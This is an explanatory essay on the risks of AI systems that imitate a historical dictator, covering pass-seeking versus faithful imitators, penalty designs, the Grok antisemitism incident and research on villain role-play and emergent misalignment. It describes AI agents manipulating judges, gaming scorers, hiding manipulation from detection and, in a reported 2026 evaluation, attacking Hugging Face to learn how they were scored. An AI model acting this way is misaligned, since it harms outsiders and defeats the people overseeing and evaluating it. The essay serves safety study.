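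The target matters to the pass-seeking imitator only because the judge has some idea of what he was like, and he does not appear in the imitator's formula.

It isn't obvious what a dead dictator would do in a computer program's place. *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, suggests imagining a person who operates the AI by remote control. A faithful imitator of a dictator then does what he would do if he controlled the system from a keyboard.

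A system that always takes the most likely action is more predictable than any person. Suppose that when officials disappointed the dictator, he had one in twenty shot and dismissed the rest. A system that imitated him this way would dismiss them all. A more accurate imitator would choose each action as often as he did, so it would do more harm by having one in twenty shot.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious kind of faithful imitator. When it is unsure what the person it imitates would do, it asks them, and it asks less often as it learns. It is designed so that events unfold much as they would if the person were acting. Events that would be unlikely under the person therefore stay fairly unlikely under the imitator, which makes it about as safe as the person. This design would not make it safe to imitate a dead dictator, because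 he can't answer questions and mass killing was not unlikely under him.

### With and without the power to act

The possible harm also depends on whether the system can act as well as write, for example by running programs, spending money or giving orders that people obey.

| | Text only | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful imitator | Propaganda, threats and advice in the dictator's manner | Carries out the dictator's aims |
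| Pass-seeking imitator | Deceives or manipulates the judge | Uses any means that make the verdict more likely, including ones the dictator never used |

A machine that faithfully imitates a dictator but can only write does harm by influencing its readers. It can defend a massacre as the dictator would have, or write new propaganda about current events in a voice his admirers trust. It may also try to recruit its readers to act for it, as a man who spent his life gathering power probably would.

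Commenters debated this case under *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a post by Houshalter on the online forum LessWrong. When someone brought up Hitler, Houshalter replied that Hitler was just a man, and that questioning an imitation of him would be like writing him a letter and reading the answer. Others objected that oratory may be exactly the skill that gets a prisoner released, and that Hitler took only 13 years to gain power in Germany. Houshalter is probably right about a single exchange of letters, since Hitler was good at stirring up crowds, and a sceptical reader with time to think is harder to win over. But a chatbot can write to millions of people and needs to persuade only some of them.

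An imitator that is trying to pass and can only write will concentrate on the judge. If the judge expects a brute, the imitator will write more brutally than the dictator did in his letters. It may also flatter the judge, invent evidence, or make the judge afraid to give the wrong verdict.

A faithful imitator with the power to act carries out the aims of the person it imitates. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin signed lists that condemned tens of thousands of people to death. If an imitator of Stalin controlled a police force, it would sign such lists whether or not anyone was judging the imitation. It could do this without deceiving anyone or having any fault in its programming.

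If a system that is trying to pass as a dictator can act in the world, the harm it does depends on what convinces the judge. It might never arrest anyone if the judge looks only at prose style, but if the judge thinks the real man would have had a disloyal general shot by now, the system has a reason to have the general shot. It may also use means the dictator didn't have. For example, a system imitating Stalin might break into a computer to read his private papers.

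The papers would be an instrumental goal, something the system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. Learning how the judge decides and staying switched on until the verdict would also be instrumental goals. A faithful imitator has instrumental goals too, but it copies them from the target. If the dictator built up a secret police to protect his rule, the imitator will have that goal as well.

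### What a penalty would have to be

In an invented example, an imitator's only objective is to pass the test as often as possible, and it has three options. It passes 60% of the time if it answers honestly from published sources, 75% if it first takes a private archive that its designers have forbidden it to use, and 95% if it manipulates the judge. It manipulates the judge because that option has the highest pass rate.

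The designers could subtract a penalty from the score of each forbidden option. The table gives the penalties in percentage points of the pass rate.

| Penalty for the archive | Penalty for manipulation | Score for honest answers | Score for the archive | Score for manipulation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 95 | Manipulation |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 65 | Manipulation |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 55 | Archive |
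| 40 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 55 | Honest answers |

The system answers honestly only if the penalty is more than 15 points for using the archive and more than 35 for manipulation. If the designers penalize only manipulation, the system uses the archive. In practice it could also use a method they hadn't thought of and so hadn't penalized.

These figures hold only if the designers always catch manipulation. If they catch it only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 350 points, three and a half times the value of a certain pass. The penalty also gives the system a reason to hide its manipulation, and each time it halves the chance of detection, the necessary penalty doubles.

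Designers can disconnect the system from the archive, but not from the judge, because the test consists of talking to the judge.

Another common remedy is to penalize the system for behaving differently from a trusted model. In an imitation task, the obvious model is a prediction of the target, and the result is a mixture of the two imitators. With the usual form of this penalty, the system chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

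$$q(a)\, e^{\,p(a)/\beta}$$

where $q(a)$ is the probability that the target would take the action, $p(a)$ is its pass rate, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the target would answer honestly 90% of the time, take the archive 9% of the time and manipulate the judge 1% of the time. With a heavy penalty ($\beta = 1$), the system also manipulates the judge about 1% of the time. With a light one ($\beta = 0.05$), it does so about 80% of the time.

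A heavy penalty therefore keeps the system close to the target, which is useful only if the target behaves well. If the dictator would manipulate the judge half of the time, take the archive 10% of the time and answer honestly otherwise, the system under a heavy penalty still manipulates the judge 58% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a penalty may fail to control an advanced system even if the people behind the trusted model are trustworthy. This matters for current AI because, according to the paper, all the leading language models combine training on rewards with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive model. None of them is therefore a pure example of either imitator.

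### The attack on Hugging Face

A system doing harm to get a better verdict is no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

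According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The incident did not involve imitation, so it can't show how a system would behave if it had to pass as someone. The agents were also being tested on hacking, which made an attack a more natural step than it would be for a system that writes letters. Their motive is uncertain because METR had to reconstruct it partly from transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Still, the incident is good evidence that capable systems may harm outsiders to learn how they are being scored. A system trying to pass as someone is scored by the judge, so it would have an obvious reason to find out how the judge decides.

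### Imitation as a safety measure

Some writers on AI safety have proposed imitation as a way to make advanced systems less dangerous. In Houshalter's proposal, one AI solves a problem and tries to make the solution look like a human's work. A second AI, with more computing power, estimates the probability that a human produced it. Humans don't hide dangerous messages in their answers or hack their readers' minds, so the second AI would detect a solution that tried to do either.

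The first AI in this scheme is a pass-seeking imitator, and the scheme works only if the judge is hard to fool and impossible to influence. Commenters doubted both conditions. Hiding a message is much easier than finding one, so even a judge with far more computing power might miss it. An AI that gets its reward from a separate judge also has an incentive to take control of the judge or the reward. One commenter proposed making the judge a calculation inside the first AI, so that there would be no separate judge to take control of. Houshalter had similarly suggested that the test need not take place, as long as the AI acts as if it will.

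Christiano considers what he calls a copycat, a system that faithfully imitates its own user. The idea is attractive because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. But Christiano rejects it because a machine can rarely copy a person exactly, and an inexact copy may be nothing like the person.

In his example, a human stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If it always stacks them, it never matches the human, who never takes ten seconds, whereas if it always knocks them over, it matches the human 5% of the time. By several natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the human best by knocking the blocks over every time.

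The same reasoning is alarming when applied to a dictator. Suppose he spent 95% of his working time on negotiations too subtle for the system to reproduce, and 5% signing death sentences, which it could easily reproduce. By the same measures, the system would imitate him best by signing death sentences all day.

*Just Imitate Humans?*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the reply to Christiano that a good predictor will learn whatever human behavior it can, and that failures like the robot's come from too little data or a poor method of prediction. This is reasonable for a living user who can supply more examples, but for a dead dictator the data is fixed, and nobody can check the imitation against decisions he never made.

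Christiano's own response is to fall back on maximization, for example by having the AI maximize a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. This is essentially the pass-seeking objective with the rater as judge, so designers who want a faithful imitator may end up building a pass-seeking one because they have no better way to train it.

### How much ability a copy needs

Imitating someone exactly can require more ability than the person has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of danger from advanced AI, points out that people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, building a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master is harder than building one that beats him. The imitating program has to find good moves and also predict which of them the master would miss.

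If Yudkowsky is right, a system that could pass as a dictator under long questioning by the best historians would probably be more capable than the dictator. It would use the extra ability only to predict him if it aimed to imitate him faithfully, but would use it to convince the judge if it aimed to pass. The argument does not apply to short, easy tests, since GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in San Diego by posing as a teenager who knew very little.

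Two works make different but compatible claims about whether an imitator can exceed human ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a system trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers train AI on almost all available text, not on one person, so it can draw on more knowledge than any individual has. It can also work faster, use software tools and copy itself. Both claims can be true because a system may be no better than one person at each decision and still achieve far more than that person could.

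A dictator can read only so many reports in a day, and he has to sleep. An imitator with his judgment could read every message in the country and decide what to do about each one. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, another forum post, treats speed as an advantage, because people could run a faithful simulation of a human alignment researcher faster as technology improves. Whether the speed is a benefit depends entirely on whom they simulate.

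Faithful imitation may also arrive too late to be a useful safety measure. One participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much narrower goal than human-level AI of any kind, so developers would probably reach a dangerous system first. The reply was that any AI able to take over the world would also have to understand people very well. But an AI could probably outwit people without knowing, for example, which memories a particular photograph brings back, while an exact imitator might need to know that.

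### A test strong enough to guarantee safety

*Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI*, a forum post, claims that success in a strong enough Turing test would imply aligned AI. It assumes that for every human there could be a machine copy whose outputs no detector could distinguish from the person's. The detector may be any combination of people and machines that performs at most $10^{35}$ computing operations. It compares many copies of the person, in various moods and over about a year, with an equal number of copies of the machine.

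In the post's thought experiment, machine copies then replace the people who run the world, one at a time, starting at the top. If a replacement noticeably changed the course of events, the rest of the world would have detected the machine, which contradicts the assumption that it can't be detected. Eventually machines run everything, and the results are the same as under human government. The post calls an AI friendly if it produces these results.

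The argument doesn't fully justify the step from one replacement to many. In any finite test, "indistinguishable" means that a difference is too small to detect, and small differences can add up. If each replacement changes the probability of some disaster by up to one in a million, several hundred thousand replacements could change it by a large amount.

Critics on LessWrong raised a more basic objection, that a machine might behave like the person during the test and differently afterwards. A bank can test job applicants for honesty, but a skilled con artist will pass and steal the money once hired. The post's author replied that such a machine would not have passed, because the strong test covers behaviour in all circumstances, including when nobody is looking. This answers the objection, but it makes the test a definition rather than a procedure anyone could carry out. No experimenter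 can observe a machine in all circumstances, so nobody could know that a particular machine had passed in time for the result to be useful.

An AI that passed perfectly as a dictator would not be reassuring. The post calls an AI friendly if it gives the same results as the existing human government, so a perfect copy of a murderous government would count as friendly. The post also defines friendliness by how well an AI does compared with the best possible human team, which is unlikely to include a copy of a dictator.

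### Cohen and Hutter's argument

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of imitators. It argues that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

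The argument is about faithful imitators. Cohen and Hutter think the risk is much greater from long-term planning systems that developers train to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. An imitator whose goal is to pass, and which has the power to act, could easily be such a system, because it has to seem human only to the judge.

Cohen and Hutter also answer the worry that a system might imitate people only until its training ends, because part of it has its own goal and cooperates during training in order to act freely later. They reply that, during training, this part would only approve the output of the part that imitates humans. A component that always approved the output would work equally well, so further training should gradually remove the scheming part or put it to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on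 how engineers build future systems.

Vasco Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but not with its main argument. Barnett argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so the lack of a takeover is weak evidence about whether anyone would want one. There is no historical record of what a system with human motives and much greater power would do. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't be very powerful.

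Grilo replied that most people who suddenly received $10 million would not take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would not either. Barnett thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would.

Grilo's reply fails for a dictator, whoever is right about ordinary people. People who become dictators are unusually interested in power, and many keep seeking more long after they have enough to live in luxury. A faithful imitator would share that interest. As Cohen and Hutter observe, no one has gained total control, but some dictators tried to conquer a continent and stopped only when other countries defeated them. Barnett's distinction between being unwilling and being unable matters more for these men than for almost anyone else.

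The same difficulty affects Cohen and Hutter's answer to David Krueger, an AI researcher who worried that a system might learn to plan like a human without learning the limits that humans observe. Unlimited planning is simpler than human planning, so a system might learn it instead. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the two apart, since nothing in the data looks like a successful plan to rule the world. They are probably right if the data describe people in general. But a dictator's career is closer to unlimited planning, so a system that learned mainly from it would have less evidence of the usual limits.

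### Taking on a notorious character

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes a model that comes to believe it is a villain. The model reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips. Clippy's situation resembles its own, and the thought "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions. At first it gives the idea a probability of perhaps 0.001%. It then starts to favour actions Clippy would take and treats its own behaviour as further evidence. The probability rises to 0.1% and keeps growing, and the model eventually breaks out of its test environment.

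Cohen and Hutter restate this as a three-step argument about pure imitation. An imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as it expects the story to go. The story ends with human extinction, so the imitator causes human extinction.

They answer that the belief is unlikely to arise by default, because the true explanation of the training data is that humans wrote it. Someone could produce the belief on purpose, as happened with ChaosGPT, a program whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the real world. The author can write that the AI seized control but can't supply a plan that works, so the character wouldn't conquer anything even if the author's word processor were connected to the internet.

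This answers the restated argument well, but Branwen's model learns from rewards as well as by imitation. It acts on a tiny probability of being Clippy because it predicts that Clippy's plan would bring an enormous reward. Cohen and Hutter therefore show that a pure imitator, which is a different and safer kind of machine, would not behave like the one in the story.

Neither part of their answer applies to a dictator. The system doesn't have to arrive at the belief by accident, because its task is to pass as this man. And unlike fiction about superintelligence, the historical record describes methods that worked. Historians have explained in detail how dictators divided their opponents, took over the police and made officials afraid of one another. The imitator needs no plan beyond human ability, because the dictator was human. These methods might not suit a computer program, which has no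 party or army behind it, and many of the men who tried them failed. But the claim that human writing contains no working plan is false when the goal is to seize a country.

### When the target killed millions

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, so a system could kill tens of millions of people without contradicting it. Their argument even gives a reason to think an imitator of a mass murderer would be unsafe. They expect an advanced imitator to be accurate, and an accurate imitator of this dictator would kill people if it had the power.

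Their argument still gives some reason to expect that the very worst outcome, human extinction, would be avoided. Grilo suggests that people seek power partly for praise, which nobody would be left to give. Most dictators also needed living subjects, workers and soldiers. But Geoffrey Miller replied to Grilo's post that imitation could easily become an extinction risk if the people being imitated want human extinction, or want a large share of humanity to die, as he thought many people do.

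A dictator's wishes can change when he is losing. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, transport and supplies, although the German people would need them to survive after the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, obstructed the order, and many local officials did not carry it out. A machine imitating Hitler might not predict such an order from records of his earlier years alone, but might give one if it had records of his whole life.

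The order failed because Hitler depended on other people. Every dictator has needed thousands of people to make arrests, drive trains and guard prisoners, and some of those people delay, warn the victims or refuse. An imitator that can give orders only to people faces the same obstacle. If it acts through machines or copies of itself, the obstacle largely disappears, because a faithful copy of the dictator has no more reason to refuse than he did. The imitator could then kill more people than the dictator did, even if it made the same decisions.

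Designers therefore reduce the danger most by limiting what the system can do. A faithful imitator that writes only to a few historians, with no tools and no access to the public, might offend them but can do little other harm. For an imitator that tries to pass the test, designers must also keep the verdict from affecting its training or reward. Even this might not be enough if its instructions tell it to convince the judge, because it could still mislead the judge with persuasive writing.

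## Models that took on a harmful character

In July 2025, Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public, although xAI had not told it to imitate him. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies to users who mention it.

### Grok on X

Musk had indicated that he wanted Grok to be less "politically correct", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* that Grok soon criticized Hollywood's "Jewish executives", repeated antisemitic memes and expressed support for Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a common name for the robot-armoured Hitler whom players fight in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

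xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. The company began deleting them and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That evening it froze the account, though people could still talk to Grok privately. It apologized on 12 July and, according to Dataconomy, restored the account the same day.

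According to xAI's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025), the company ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes a problem. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* adds that the faulty update was live for 16 hours, and that xAI described it as independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the outdated code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

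xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The language model may not have changed that day, but instructions have an effect only through the model that receives them, and a well-trained model should be able to match the tone of a post without praising Hitler. xAI blamed the three lines as a group and gave no figures for how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether the improvements Musk announced played any part, since the faulty update must have gone live three or four days after his announcement.

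It is also unclear why xAI's checks failed. After an update in May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's instructions without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, members of Congress asked what the company had done to keep that promise and whether its tests before either update had shown warning signs.

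An instruction to reply like a human does not specify which human. The persona prompt in San Diego described a harmless teenager in some detail. Grok's instructions described no one, and the line about tone led it to imitate the author of each post, even when that author was an extremist. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes this mirroring as the cause, and Musk similarly said that Grok had been too eager to please. The word "human" may have done little harm by itself, but a developer who wants a humanlike chatbot evidently has to specify what kind of person it should resemble.

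The incident was not a Turing test, because Grok's account openly belonged to a chatbot and no interrogator had to decide whether a person was typing. The posts are also not evidence that Grok had long-term aims. They were short replies to other people's posts, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that Grok was working towards anything beyond the next reply.

### Models that play villains badly

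*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are worse at playing villains on request than at playing heroes, although Grok praised Hitler without being told to. The researchers took 800 characters from a collection of scenes based on fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*; flawed but good people; egoists; and villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character's profile and a scene and continued the story in character.

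Other language models then listed every point at which the performance did not fit the character, and rated each inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the sum of those ratings, $D_m$ is the highest of them and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. With ten turns, one inconsistency rated 4 and another rated 2, a character would get 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

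| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The decline is consistent but not large. If the dialogues were equally long, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains amounts to roughly one more minor inconsistency per character. Most of it occurs between flawed but good people and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice.

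Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of a model's training that teaches it to be honest, helpful and harmless. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the villains' traits with the highest penalties, and all three conflict with what safety training rewards. One scene called for two scheming rulers to test each other with veiled provocations, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats. Yi and colleagues suggest that the model replaced manipulation with bullying because safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than plain aggression.

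If they are right, a low score can reflect training rather than a lack of ability. A model may be able to write a convincing liar but have learned not to. Similar training probably made the Himmler in the Historical Figures app apologetic. A model that failed to pass as a dictator might therefore pass after different training.

Rarity is a less likely explanation. Only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection are villains, so models may have had less practice with them. But egoists are more common there than paragons (27.5% against 23.6%), and they still scored half a point lower.

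Comparisons between models give weaker evidence for the role of safety training. Yi and colleagues say that performance drops most in the most strongly safety-trained models, but they judge the strength of that training largely by reputation. In the table, chat rank is a model's position on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Model | Developer | Villain score | Villain rank (of 18) | Chat rank |
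|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 2.96 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.54 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | Anthropic | 2.53 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 2.33 | 18 | 10 |

Anthropic's models did worse at playing villains than their chat ranks would suggest. But Qwen3-Max came last, and Grok 4 scored almost the same as Claude, although xAI was not known for strict safety training. The trait scores also don't fully fit the explanation. Villains described as loyal had a higher average penalty (3.74) than those described as cruel (3.33), though only 23 villains were described as loyal. A better test would compare one model before and after its safety training. It would also use some human raters, because a language model trained to be harmless may misjudge how a villain talks.

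Playing villains poorly does not guarantee that a model will behave well. Yi and colleagues measured how well models play a part, and a model that writes unconvincing villains could still give dangerous advice when it is not playing a character.

### Training a model to play one role

Yi and colleagues assigned characters by prompt, and the effect of such a prompt on safety can fade over a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a persona were at first more likely than the same models without one both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more harmful requests and moved back towards their usual behaviour.

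Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so its effects do not depend on a prompt that the model may gradually stop following. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, while the copies refused 74.8% on average.

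Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The copy playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the copy playing Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copy playing the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. These differences are the best evidence that the character matters. The average fall in refusals would be weak evidence on its own, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning on ordinary material can also make a model less safe.

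Zhao and colleagues also developed a remedy that flags lines in the training material that look more typical of an unsafe model than of the character. It penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour on those lines, using the same kind of penalty that keeps an imitator close to a trusted model. The method flagged 40% of Freddy Krueger's lines and 20% of Hawking's. The table gives average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, for ten characters.

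| Model | Original | Ordinary role-play training | Training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Gemma lost less than 7 percentage points from ordinary training and Llama lost 22, so the danger depends on the model as well as the character. The remedy recovered more than half of each loss and lowered role-playing scores little or not at all. But those scores measure how closely the wording matches reference answers, so they might not reveal that a protected villain had become too nice, the failure Yi and colleagues describe. The models were small, with at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and larger ones might respond differently.

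Training a model to take on a character can also make it safer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a safety-minded character as a defence. Earlier work had found that just prompting a model with a positive persona gave it little protection.

### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on Freddy Krueger's lines becomes less careful, which is not very surprising because the character is a murderer. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material starts to behave harmfully across a broad range of situations, is stranger because the training material contains no villain.

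In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50%.

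These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. Answers were also worse when a question had the same format as the training material, so a test with ordinary questions can miss some of the problem.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with several others. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The second comparison is the most informative, because the code is identical and only the apparent intention differs. In the harmful version, the assistant secretly betrays the user, and the model seems to learn something about what sort of assistant would do that.

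A model that had learned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The model trained on flawed code still refused most such requests, but it gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Refusal rates, which Zhao and colleagues used to measure safety, would therefore largely miss emergent misalignment. A developer who trains a model to play a villain needs to test for both compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment.

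Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained as an assistant. The effect therefore does not require safety training.

### Strengthening a character the model already has

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to represent many kinds of people from the text it reads, and training on harmful material strengthens the malicious ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls these kinds of people "personas", some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. Bad code is evidence of a bad author, and a model that becomes more like that author will also answer other questions as the author would.

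Researchers have looked for these personas inside the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to be active for a particular kind of text. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes and see how the model's answers change.

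In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers report finding several such features in GPT-4o. One, which they call a toxic persona, responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training data. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data reversed much of the misalignment.

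In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models from three families. Strengthening a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in misaligned versions of another model, Gemma 2 9B, reduced their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. The 62% is the best result from many attempts, and only a fifth of the features that looked promising had any such effect. But features chosen at random almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so general disruption of the network does not explain the effect.

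When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the personas come from the text models are trained on. But fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, whereas fine-tuning it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The questions and answers may have more effect because they show an assistant behaving badly, though Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that something in machine-written text is responsible.

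Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same passages with the speaker presented once as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, largely shared a small set of directions. When he removed these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

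However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so broad misalignment may have disappeared partly because the model had learned so little from the harmful material. Adding the directions is better evidence because it produced misalignment without any training. Nadaf worked alone and tested only one model, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment.

Another of his results does not fit the account well. Models he trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o. Small models may be poor at picking up the author's intention, but the account's most persuasive evidence is that code that betrays the user causes more misalignment than code meant for teaching, and this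 model's answers did not show that pattern.

The helpful character also seems to weaken in misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in these models, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. But weakening many of those features in a normal model did little to make it misaligned. Losing the helpful character may therefore make misalignment easier without being enough to cause it.

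### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. On the leading account, the model can still represent the full range of characters, but training has led it to play a worse one as the assistant.

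They compared three versions of each of four large models: the original, one trained on flawed code and one trained on secure code. Each version played 100 ordinary characters, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. It answered each question ten times as each character, so each version gave 30,000 answers.

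After training on flawed code, the models chose the ends of the scale much more often, so characters who had held moderate opinions tended to hold extreme ones. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on flawed code.

The models also contradicted themselves more. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

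where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average spread (standard deviation) of a character's repeated answers to the same question. After training on flawed code, $R$ fell by an average of 75%, so the answers were roughly four times as spread out. After training on secure code it fell by 60%, so they were about two and a half times as spread out. Most of the lost consistency therefore came from fine-tuning of any kind, and only the remainder can support the new account.

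A comparison with toxic characters is stronger evidence against the idea that the model simply becomes a villain. When the original models played characters such as a vindictive gossip columnist, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, and most of them gave higher ratings to other values such as authority and purity. None of the eight toxic characters produced the same pattern. The comparison counts against the obvious kinds of villain but doesn't rule out every bad character, since a deceitful one might claim to value fairness.

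Costa and Vicente then examined the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-235B, as it took on 1,000 characters. They estimated how many independent directions the differences between characters occupied, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If ten directions have equal variation, the ratio is 10, and if one direction has all of it, the ratio is 1. In the network's final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the misaligned model than in the original. About 7 percentage points of that fall went beyond the change from secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the extra fall was only half a point. This is a small effect from a single training run of each kind.

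General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain the results. None of the four lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4o also got every answer right on a simple lookup task with the same response format as the questionnaire.

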